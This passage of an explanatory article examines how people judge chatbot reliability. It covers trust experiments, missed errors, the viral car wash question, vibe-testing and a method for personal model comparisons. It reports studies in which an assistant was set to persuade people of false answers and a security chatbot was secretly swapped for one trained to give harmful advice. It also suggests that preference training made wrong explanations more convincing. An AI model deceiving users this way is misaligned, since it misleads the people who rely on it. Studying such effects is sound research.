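| Experiment 3: a question the person had right and felt sure about (97 people) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

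In the third experiment, the hardest test for the assistant, participants were 95% sure of their answer on average, and they were right, so everyone who switched was misled. With feedback, 67% followed an assistant that had been right four times and 21% followed one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, 38% followed the assistant that had been right and 48% followed the one that had been wrong.

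That last difference is not significant (*p* = 0.351). With 97 people, the figures are compatible with anything from a 10-point advantage for the helpful assistant to a 30-point advantage for the unhelpful one, so they don't show that people preferred bad advice. The evidence that feedback matters is much stronger. The researchers assigned feedback at random in this experiment, and the assistant's record made a far bigger difference with feedback than without it (*p* < 0.001).

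Feedback did not protect everyone. The assistant's wrong fifth answer misled people more often when they knew its first four had been right (67%) than when they had used the same assistant without feedback (38%). Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but they could not have known from four correct answers that the fifth would be wrong.

### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, 83% of people switched when GPT-5 disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any record. In the fifth conversation, 90% of those whose assistant had been helpful switched, which was not a significant rise. An exploratory comparison that allowed for how often the assistant was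 right did find an increase, from 74% to 90%, so a good record may increase reliance, though there was little room for it to grow.

In the first experiment, the share of participants who changed their answer when the unhelpful assistant disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. For the mixed assistant, it fell from 77% to 54%. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, reliance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

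Even without feedback, people were more likely to accept the assistant's answer when it was right. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched 81% of the time when the assistant disagreed with them and was right, but 48% of the time when it was wrong. Although they resisted about half of these false claims, they went on to rely on the unhelpful assistant as much as others relied on the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

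That caution made sense with these questions, because even when participants said they were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. Disagreeing with the assistant was therefore weak evidence that it was wrong. Half of the unhelpful assistant's false claims also matched what the participant already believed, so participants had no disagreement to notice in those cases.

Even people who came to distrust the assistant sometimes followed it. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its final answer. They were so unsure of their own answers that about 40% would have switched by chance.

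These figures do not give rates for ordinary chatbots. The assistant was trying to deceive people, whereas a normal chatbot's errors are mostly accidental and mixed in with correct answers. Participants earned nothing extra for being right and had all five conversations in one sitting. Everyone in the experiments without feedback was a student at the same American university. The experiments also did not test the weaker feedback that people get in everyday life, such as a friend's doubt or a conflicting website, rather than an official verdict.

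### Human advisers and one-line hints

In the third experiment, some participants got a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer instead of a conversation. These hints persuaded 17% of people in the fifth round, compared with 42% for conversations. The hints' record also mattered, since among people given feedback, 25% followed a hint after four correct ones and 6% after four wrong ones. People may simply have learned whether the source was worth following, and the assistant's arguments may have added to its influence whatever its record.

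The fourth experiment compared how 263 people used advice from GPT-5 and from human advisers. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them, people's final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A helpful record raised reliance on the AI in the final conversation from 55% to 90%. Reliance on human advisers rose from 45% to 51%, which was not a significant increase.

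This may have more to do with how well the advisers argued than with greater trust in AI advisers, which is how Jones and colleagues describe it. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and 48% of the time they had to argue against their own original answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. About half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than the rest.

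### How missed errors distort the count

A user who grades the answers herself counts only the failures she notices. If she never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, then

apparent failure rate = failure rate × share of failures noticed

Suppose a system fails 30% of the time and a user notices 40% of the failures. She sees a failure rate of 12%. If she noticed every failure, the chance of seeing no failures in ten answers would be 0.70^10, or about 3%. Because she misses some, the chance is 0.88^10, or about 28%.

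A clean run also rules out much less when the user misses some failures. Ten correctly graded successes put an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. If she notices only 40% of failures, the 26% bound applies to the rate of failures she notices, and the bound on the true rate is 26% divided by 0.4, or 65%.

Checking more answers in the same way does not help. After a thousand answers she would be almost certain that the failure rate was about 12%. She would do better to look up a few answers properly. Ten verified answers give her about as much information as 25 judged at a glance, and she can interpret them without knowing how many errors she usually misses.

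*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates how many errors people notice. The researchers asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge 15 chatbot answers to critical-thinking questions, seven of which had a planted error in the conclusion. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long. These estimates are imprecise; the one for medium-length answers ranges from 36% to 71%. A busy user might catch fewer errors, since the participants knew that their job was to judge correctness and the faulty conclusions followed reasoning that the researchers had left intact.

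The same people rejected between 19% and 29% of the correct answers. These false alarms push the apparent failure rate back up. If the user in the example also rejects 20% of correct answers, she sees a failure rate of 12% + 0.70 × 20%, or 26%. That is close to the true figure of 30%, but more than half of the answers she counts as failures are correct, so she would still have a poor idea of which answers to use.

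### Length, confidence and fluency

When people cannot verify an answer, they tend to judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a chatbot's answers were right. Each person saw 40 answers with explanations, either to academic multiple-choice questions or to trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated.

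People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For a pair with one right and one wrong answer, their estimates would have favoured the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, would have favoured it 75% to 78% of the time. The models' explanations therefore left out useful information about which answers were doubtful.

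The researchers then varied the explanations. People were more confident in answers that began with "I am sure" than in those that began with "I am not sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who takes a long, assured answer as a good sign may therefore be responding mostly to the chatbot's style.

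Confident wording can still be useful if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people estimated more accurately whether the AI was right, but the answers they chose themselves were no more accurate. People can recognize that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. When they overrode the AI on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

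In this study, people who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not noticeably better at judging the AI's answers. Jones and colleagues also found that self-rated expertise did not help people resist false arguments. Both results rely on self-ratings, so real experts might do better.

Friedman's participants caught the most errors in medium-length answers, which suggests that longer answers are not always more misleading. But the study had only seven wrong answers across three lengths, so the difference could easily come from the particular questions.

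Evidence suggests that fluency has a similar effect to confidence. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as chatbot answers became more plausible and fluent. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable".

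Training may be making this problem worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's explanations help readers spot its mistakes, mostly using other AI models as the readers. One comparison covered a small model's wrong answers to school maths problems, limited to those that had fooled readers who saw only the answer. When readers also saw the explanation, they caught 72% of these errors at one stage of the model's training, but 60% after further training on which answers people prefer. The researchers suggest that this training made the wrong explanations sound more convincing.

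Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to make mistakes that were harder to spot. This may be partly because stronger models fail mainly on harder questions. The readers trying to spot the mistakes were also AIs, which are only a rough substitute for people. In a small test, explanations did not help 19 students, who judged 84% of maths answers correctly without them and 81% with them.

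If better models make mistakes that are harder to notice, users will overestimate how much a new version has improved. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%, but the share of failures that a user notices falls from 60% to 30%. The failure rate she sees drops from 12% to 3%, which looks like a fourfold improvement, but the share of answers with an error she misses only drops from 8% to 7%.

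### Errors that show and errors that stay hidden

The share of failures a user notices also depends on the task. If a chatbot writes a program that crashes, the user finds out at once. If the program runs but counts some customers twice, it may produce a believable total that nobody questions. The user may not discover a mistake in a contract summary until months later, if ever.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice. Twelve participants followed at least some of that advice, though they had no internet access to check it.

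Most participants distrusted advice that clashed with common sense, such as turning off the automatic screen lock. Advice to run several antivirus programs at once sounded prudent, and four of the six people who received it trusted the chatbot on that task. When the chatbot gave directions that did not match the Windows menus, participants could see the mistake and trusted it less. Accurate directions made them more willing to trust it on security concepts they did not understand. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how seeing a chatbot get one part of a task right may lead people to trust it on parts they cannot check.

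Errors that users miss can also make a system look most reliable where it is hardest to check. Suppose it fails 10% of the time at both writing code and giving security advice. A user who notices 90% of the coding failures and 20% of the bad advice will see failure rates of 9% and 2%. She may conclude that the advice needs less checking than the code.

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. This figure does not measure how many answers they checked or how many errors they found.

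*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle AI errors. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and deciding not to use it. In the studies reviewed, general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Links to sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. Explanations on their own could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

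*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) directly compares ways to check AI-generated answers against a document. People who saw relevant passages from the document judged the answers about as well as people who had the full text, and they worked faster. People who saw an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on the explanation too much and made more mistakes.

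## The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, although he needed the car there to wash it. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*).

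Many people judged AI in general by the answer. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who thought it proved that AI is not very intelligent, and defenders who thought the question was unclear. The sceptics were judging AI as they would judge a person, since a person who really could not work out the answer would struggle with almost everything.

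The question is also easier to use than most spot checks because nobody needs to look up the answer. A commenter in a forum thread, *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 16, 2026*, connected this to "Gell-Mann amnesia", the habit of noticing a source's errors on familiar subjects and then trusting it on unfamiliar ones. Nearly everyone knows about walking and cars, but few people can check advice about migraines. Someone trying to avoid the habit might treat the car wash question as a rare chance to see how good all the other answers are, which would make sense if AI systems were about equally good at everything.

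### One call and ten calls

Four days after the original post, Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models through one service, published its own test of 53 models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* explains that each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On the first try, 11 of the models chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times, and only five were right every time.

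| Right answers in ten calls | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 4 to 7 | 6 |
| 1 or 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 33 |

The share of right answers hardly changed with repetition, going from 21% in the first round to 20% over the next 530 calls, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. The ten repeats were a stricter test, and they showed how much the first round depended on luck. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first call and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7 was wrong on the first call and then right six times out of ten. If Opper had repeated the single-call test, a different set of about 11 models would probably have passed.

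Sonar's one right answer also relied on a strange argument, that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. The same argument appeared in the ten repeats, but there the recommendation was to walk.

Models answer other questions inconsistently too. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 similar brainteasers, ten times each. Even the best models scored 6 to 16 percentage points lower on consistency than on accuracy, because they got some questions right on one try and wrong on another.

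Opper also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the car wash question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but by his own results they beat 46, since five models scored 100% and two scored 80%.

He also remarks that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human, but the two figures measure different things. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the share of people who got it right, and most of them would presumably say "drive" again if asked tomorrow. GPT-5 is a single system that changed its answer from one call to the next, so a user would need to ask it several times to learn whether it understands the question, while she could learn this about a friend by asking once.

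### Why the short distance wins

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how seven publicly downloadable models choose between walking and driving to a car wash. They measured how strongly each model favoured the word "walk" over "drive" as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

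In all seven models, the preference for walking fell substantially as the distance to the car wash increased. Distance would have made no difference if the need for the car determined the answer. The decline was much the same on both trips, and having to wash the car only lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount.

With Qwen3.5-27B, for example, the odds in favour of "walk" were about 450 to 1 for coffee 10 metres away and about 11 to 1 for a car wash at the same distance. The purpose of the trip affected the odds, but not enough to change the answer. The model first favoured driving at 1 kilometre for the car wash and at 3 kilometres for coffee.

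Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it had little preference for walking even when the trip was for coffee 10 metres away. The odds in favour of walking were only about 2.5 to 1, so a modest shift was enough to make it favour driving. Someone who had asked it only the car wash question would have credited it with noticing something that the other models missed.

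A right answer is therefore ambiguous too, because a model may output "drive" either because the car has to be there or because it tends to recommend driving. A user can check by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card, when the sensible answer is to walk.

Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions on this principle. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. All ten models they tested in July 2026 sometimes kept choosing the more cautious option after the reason for it was removed, in 12% to 39% of cases. The human raters did so in about 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 got every question right when the hidden requirement applied, but got 18% wrong when it did not. A user who tried only questions like the original would have thought it made no mistakes.

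### The same model at 0% and 100%

Jo, an independent researcher, became interested in the question when an interview-coaching product called InterviewMate answered it correctly and the chatbots he tried did not. InterviewMate runs on the same kind of model but adds instructions to the user's question. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with different parts of those instructions, 20 times each, with the car wash 100 metres away.

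With no instructions, the model was wrong all 20 times. Telling it to act as an expert adviser did not help. Adding facts about the user, including that her car was parked in her driveway, produced 6 right answers out of 20. Telling it instead to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order produced 17. With everything combined, it was right all 20 times.

Stating the task seems to have been the step that mattered. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the 3 wrong ones. It had the relevant knowledge even when it answered wrongly. When Jo followed up on wrong answers given without instructions and asked how the car would get washed if he walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time.

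The remedy mostly failed when it was part of a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same short set of reasoning instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it was right 100 times out of 100. He then placed those steps inside InterviewMate's current instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another. Some of the added lines encouraged it to give its conclusion first. In one case it recommended walking and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there. Jo withdrew his earlier claim that the first experiment had confirmed the product's design.

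These are small tests of two models by one person, but the differences are too large to be chance. Chatbots and other AI products also come with hidden instructions, so two people can ask the same model the same question through different products and get opposite answers. The way a researcher collects the answer can matter too. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six wordings that Li and colleagues tried, but it was right in only one of ten calls in Opper's test, which used a shorter distance and asked for reasoning.

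### A question chosen because models fail it

People shared the car wash question because the chatbots got it wrong. If the chatbots had said "drive", hardly anyone would have heard of it. Because the question spread this way, the failure is much weaker evidence of how often AI systems fail in general.

Suppose 100,000 people each ask a chatbot a different everyday question. A system that fails one question in 1,000 will produce about 100 failures, and a system that fails one in 100 will produce about 1,000. Either system will give people something absurd to share, so a user who thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be either one should still think so, more or less, after seeing a viral failure. If she instead picks a question at random herself and the chatbot fails it, the chance that it is the worse system rises from 50% to 91%.

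Selection can also change the results of formal tests. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They kept requests that a strong model failed, and when the model spotted the problem too easily, they had the request rewritten to hide it better. They state that the collection is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.6's scores varied widely across this collection and three others that test for overlooked requirements or common sense.

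| Questions | How the researchers chose them | Claude Opus 4.6's score |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 100 pairs (requirement present) | People agreed on the answers before any model was tested | 100% |
| Li and colleagues, 142 everyday scenarios | To cover many kinds of hidden requirement | 89% |
| Tang, 100 brainteasers | To target particular failures of common sense | 80% |
| Wu and colleagues, 1,145 impossible requests | A strong model had failed them | 45% |

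The tests differ in other ways, so selection explains only part of the gap. The first, for instance, offers two options, while the last requires the model to reject the request. None of these scores measures how often the model fails in ordinary use.

The number of people who saw the car wash failure adds less evidence than it seems to. If a thousand users ask the question of a model that always says "walk", together they have seen it fail one item. Different models may not provide independent evidence either. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks put a similar question to various chatbots and counted 21 failures in 51 runs. With reasoning mode switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. A user who tried all four might have thought she had four pieces of evidence, but she had little more than one.

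An earlier viral question asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Chatbots often said two, but the answer is three. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so they don't have direct access to a word's spelling. As with the car wash, anyone could see the mistake, and users who didn't know its cause could easily conclude that a system that can't count letters can't count at all. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) treats letter counting as a separate problem from counting the items in a list, which models also get wrong even though every item is visible. In tests of seven models, the wrong counts followed different patterns, and an adjustment that modestly helped one model did almost nothing for another. Mistakes that look alike to a user can therefore have different causes, and fixing one may leave the others in place.

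A developer could also train a model on a famous question, or add a line to the chatbot's hidden instructions, without improving its answers to similar questions. The forum commenter soon claimed that the big companies' chatbots had started answering correctly overnight, but only in English and with the exact wording. Nobody has confirmed this, and in Opper's test, published days later, GPT-5.2 was wrong all ten times. But Opper used the models directly, so a change to the chatbot apps alone would not have shown up in the results. In IBM's article, the researcher Marina Danilevsky also says that the question no longer works because models have learned it.

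Later models still got the question wrong at least some of the time. On Opper's site, where people can put a question to several models at once, GPT-5.5 said to drive in one session, *I want to wash my car*, and to walk in another with the same wording. Claude Opus 4.8 chose "drive" in one user's poll with two fixed options, but recommended walking in a poll with open answers. These single answers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The best current models rarely failed Kelly and colleagues' simple prompts, though those covered different tasks.

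### How far the failure generalizes

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The proof implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems exactly. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, called the proof's construction completely new.

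An attentive person who could prove such a theorem would rarely fail the car wash question. The AI that produced the proof is newer than the chatbots that answered "walk" in February, so these results do not show that a single system could prove the theorem and fail the question. But anyone who had concluded from the car wash answers that AI could not reason would have badly underestimated what it could do in mathematics eight months later. The proof also does not guarantee that a chatbot will give sensible advice about errands.

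Opper's results also suggest that the question is a poor measure of general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model from an older generation, was right all ten times. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were much stronger overall, were never right. Flash Lite's answers may have taken the car's location into account or may just have reflected a bias towards driving, and the results are consistent with either explanation.

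Such questions are still worth asking. *The Carwash Test*, which sets out the method behind repeated trials from March to May 2026, uses the question to test whether a system keeps track of what a problem is about when a detail such as a short distance suggests the wrong answer. The paper accepts that this does not measure general capability. But people often act on the first answer they get, so a mistake there matters even if the system would correct it when challenged.

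A model that says to walk to the car wash is likely to make the same mistake about a tyre shop, so a user has good reason to check its advice on similar errands. The six models that told Li and colleagues to walk were also wrong on 63 of 72 attempts at two similar questions, about filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre. A larger test covered 14 models and five kinds of hidden requirement. Twelve of the models did worst on the kind in the car wash question, where some object has to be at the destination. Average accuracy was 62% on these questions and between 82% and 93% on the other four kinds.

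The warning is less useful for other kinds of requirement. In the paired test, when the requirement applied, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time if an object had to be at the destination, and almost always if the problem was something else, such as a shop that did not offer the service. When it answered in its own words in the larger test, the gap was smaller, with 61% on the first kind and 74% to 99% on the others.

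A user can learn more from the car wash question by asking it several times in new chats, which shows whether the first answer was luck. Replacing the car wash with a tyre shop shows whether the model can handle a less famous version, and asking about a gift card shows whether it recommends driving whatever the errand. She could also write her own question and keep it private, as some technical users do, so that no developer can train a model on it.

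## How technical users test models with their own prompts

Some people keep a stock of private questions. When a new model comes out, they give it a bug they recently fixed or an email they had to write, and compare its answer with their usual model's. This informal testing is called *vibe-testing*. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (April 2026), Itzhak, Habba and colleagues surveyed people about vibe-testing, collected public examples and built an automated version.

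The 51 people in the survey volunteered after seeing posts on social media. Nearly all had a technical background or were AI experts, and 92% used AI every day, so they were not typical users. Of those who answered each question, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had at least once found that a model felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how closely their impressions matched published scores, half chose 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, and 23% chose 2 or 3.

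When asked what mattered most in an answer, 92% of respondents included correctness, 59% clarity and structure, and 41% fit with their own work. Most tried tasks from their work (73%) and compared several models (65%), but only 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed. About half made up their prompts as they went along, and 10% had a consistent set of prompts.

The team also studied 40 public comparisons of models, half of them YouTube reviews and the rest Reddit threads, blog posts and news articles. They found these by searching for phrases such as "feels" and "I prefer", so the collection shows the variety of vibe tests but not how common each kind is. Testers personalized their prompts by adding details of a real project, naming an audience, setting strict format rules or deliberately leaving the request vague. They also judged the models by their own criteria,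 which included correctness, clarity, tone, whether an answer could go straight into their work and whether the model kept ignoring instructions.

### Simulating the user

The automated version starts with a short description of a user, which a language model can turn into a profile. One profile is for a student with little Python experience who wants clear explanations, and another is for an experienced developer who wants efficient code and little commentary. Each profile weights the qualities of an answer from 1 to 5. The student's profile gives clarity a 5 and fit with existing work a 2, while the developer's gives clarity a 3 and fit a 5.

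Next, a language model rewrites standard programming problems as that user might ask them. One original problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the rewritten versions, the beginner asks for readable code with an explanation before each block, and the developer asks for the finished function and a very brief note. The team also made neutral paraphrases to check whether any rewording would have the same effect.

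Two models then answer each problem. If only one answer passes the problem's automatic tests, that answer wins. Otherwise, language models judge the two answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, and the profile's weights set how much each quality counts toward the verdict. Each judge sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, because position can affect its choice.

The table gives the share of problems on which GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

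| Simulated user | GPT-4o, original prompts | GPT-4o, personalized prompts | GPT-OSS-20B, original prompts | GPT-OSS-20B, personalized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 94% | 3% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 77% | 1% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 97% | 8% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 82% | 91% | 58% |

The neutral paraphrases changed little. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 8% of those comparisons against GPT-4o, compared with 9% on the original prompts.

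The judge's point of view strongly affected the results even when the prompts were the same. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the developer, though both judgments were based on the same single answer from each model to each problem. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor. When the beginner's prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 supplied them and usually won. A real beginner who tested GPT-5.1 with bare textbook problems might therefore reject it, even though it would suit her well if she told it what she needed.

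Personalization did not always matter this much. For the beginner, the larger of two Qwen models won 54% of comparisons with either kind of prompt.

These win rates are also a poor measure of correctness, which most people in the survey cared about. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o both solved about 93% of the original problems. When the researchers counted those as ties, GPT-5.1 won only 2% to 4% of comparisons. The large changes in the table mostly reflect how the models presented answers to easy problems.

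No real users took part in the main comparisons. As a check, six graduate students judged 32 pairs of answers from the point of view of a beginner or an advanced developer. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on original prompts but only 50% on personalized ones, where they agreed with one another 40% of the time. The students found the longer answers tiring and sometimes skimmed them, so the low agreement doesn't prove the AI judges wrong. But the check didn't confirm the key result, that personalized prompts change which model wins.

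GPT-5.1 also wrote the personalized prompts and judged some of its own answers. Excluding judges that were also competing lowered GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B from 58% to 40% for the developer, but only from 77% to 72% for the beginner. The personalized prompts were much longer and more specific than the originals. Adding one to three words, such as "simple", raised the beginner's figure only from 3% to 16%, so most of the effect came from the fuller rewriting. All these models are now out of date, but it still makes sense for a user to test a model with the details and instructions she would normally give it.

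### What ten comparisons settle

Suppose a user compares two models on ten of her own prompts and prefers the new one on seven. If the models are equally good for her and there are no ties, each comparison is like a coin flip. The new model would then win at least seven comparisons in 176 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, or about 17% of the time. The old model is just as likely to win at least seven, so one or the other will do so about 34% of the time.

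The next table compares this case with two in which the new model really is better for her.

| Wins for the new model | Models equally good | New model wins 60% in the long run | New model wins 70% in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 | 38% | 63% | 85% |
| At least 7 of 10 | 17% | 38% | 65% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 5% | 17% | 38% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1% | 5% | 15% |

Suppose a user compares a new model with an old one on ten prompts. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, she would need the new model to win at least nine before she could rule out that the two are equally good. A new model that wins 70% of such comparisons in the long run would win nine or more only 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, she would need about 50 prompts. For a model that wins 60%, she would need about 200.

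She doesn't always need that much evidence. If the models cost the same and switching is easy, the winner of seven comparisons is probably the better choice. But that result doesn't justify paying much more for the model or no longer checking its work.

### Relevance and bias

Personal tests are useful because they cover the user's own work, whereas a benchmark averages over tasks she may never do. They can also help her decide what to measure. Some developers interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of people building products with language models, used quick "vibe checks" to choose what to test more formally.

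It is harder to establish how much people's preferences differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which come from chess, but only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from all the votes at once.

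But these users had entered an average of 59 prompts, and the data covered 20 models, which leaves roughly six comparisons per model. Even people with identical tastes would produce different rankings from so few votes. Bradley–Terry can give extreme scores to a model that has won or lost all of its few comparisons, which may explain the method's lower figure. Like the ten-prompt test, the study cannot easily separate personal taste from luck.

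Knowing which model wrote an answer can also bias a user's judgment of the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people did three tasks with a GPT or Claude model. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. Before using it, people told it was a better model rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for those told it was a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though the quality of the finished work depended on the actual model and not on the description.

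The description also changed how people worked. When inventing funny acronyms, participants who expected too much of the model sent more messages, and shorter ones. Users who improvise their prompts may therefore test a famous model differently from an obscure one, as well as grade it differently. However, each participant used only one model, and comparing models side by side might reduce the bias.

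Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a similar pattern when they offered people a choice between a five-star model and a more energy-efficient three-star one. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose the three-star model reported lower satisfaction (median 5.33) than the 105 who chose the five-star one (median 6.00). Because participants chose their own model, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

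A tester's standards can also change while she is grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift". Participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they discovered some of them only by grading. One noticed partway through that some outputs kept the hashtags from the original tweets. A tester who compares two models by grading all of one's answers before the other's may hold them to different standards.

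Users' standards also change over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, equivalent to about 10 points over six months. The rise also appeared when the researchers followed individual voters, and controlling for the kinds of prompts people wrote barely reduced it.

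Most of the votes were cast in 2024, and that year the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Side-by-side preferences were therefore more stable than judgments of whether an answer was good enough. A user who compares a new model with her memory of how good the old one seemed last year may underrate the new one.

### A better personal test

Suppose a data analyst wants to know whether a new model should replace her current one. Before trying the new model, she uses a simple rule to pick 30 tasks from her recent work, such as taking every third request in her chat history. The rule keeps her from choosing only tasks that went badly. If both models fail 20% of tasks independently and she picks 20 that her current model got wrong, the new model will solve about 16 of them and look far better than the current one, even though both fail equally often. She also gives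 both models the same text, including her usual context and instructions.

She then tries both models on five other tasks to work out what she cares about. She might decide that the figures must be right, the code must run without editing and a shorter explanation is better. She writes these criteria down, discards the practice tasks and sticks to the list.

Each model answers every task three times in new chats, because answers vary between runs. A colleague or a short script pairs the answers, removes the models' names and shuffles the order. Because a wrong total can look convincing, the analyst checks the figures against results she has already verified before choosing the answer she prefers. She also guesses which model wrote it. If most of her guesses are right, she can recognize the models by their style, and the test was not really blind.

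A model wins a task if she prefers its answer in at least two of the three pairs. She should count this as one result, not three, because repeated answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. At two minutes a pair, the grading takes three hours. If she has time for only 30 pairs, she will usually learn more about how the models perform across her work by using each task once than by using ten tasks three times.

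Before looking at the results, she decides what score would convince her. If the models were equally good, one or the other would win at least 21 of the 30 tasks only about 4% of the time. A new model that wins 70% of such tasks in the long run would reach 21 about 59% of the time, but one that wins 60% would do so only about 18% of the time, so with 30 tasks she would usually miss an advantage that small.

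She should also count each model's errors, because the better of two models may still be unreliable. Even if the new model gets all 30 tasks right on its first try, its failure rate on this kind of work could plausibly be almost 10%.

When the next model comes out, she can reuse the same tasks, replacing any that no longer resemble her work. If she has saved the old answers, she can grade them again, mixed in with the new ones, instead of relying on her old grades. That way, she applies the same standards to both, even if she has become harder to please.

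## How trust changes with months of use

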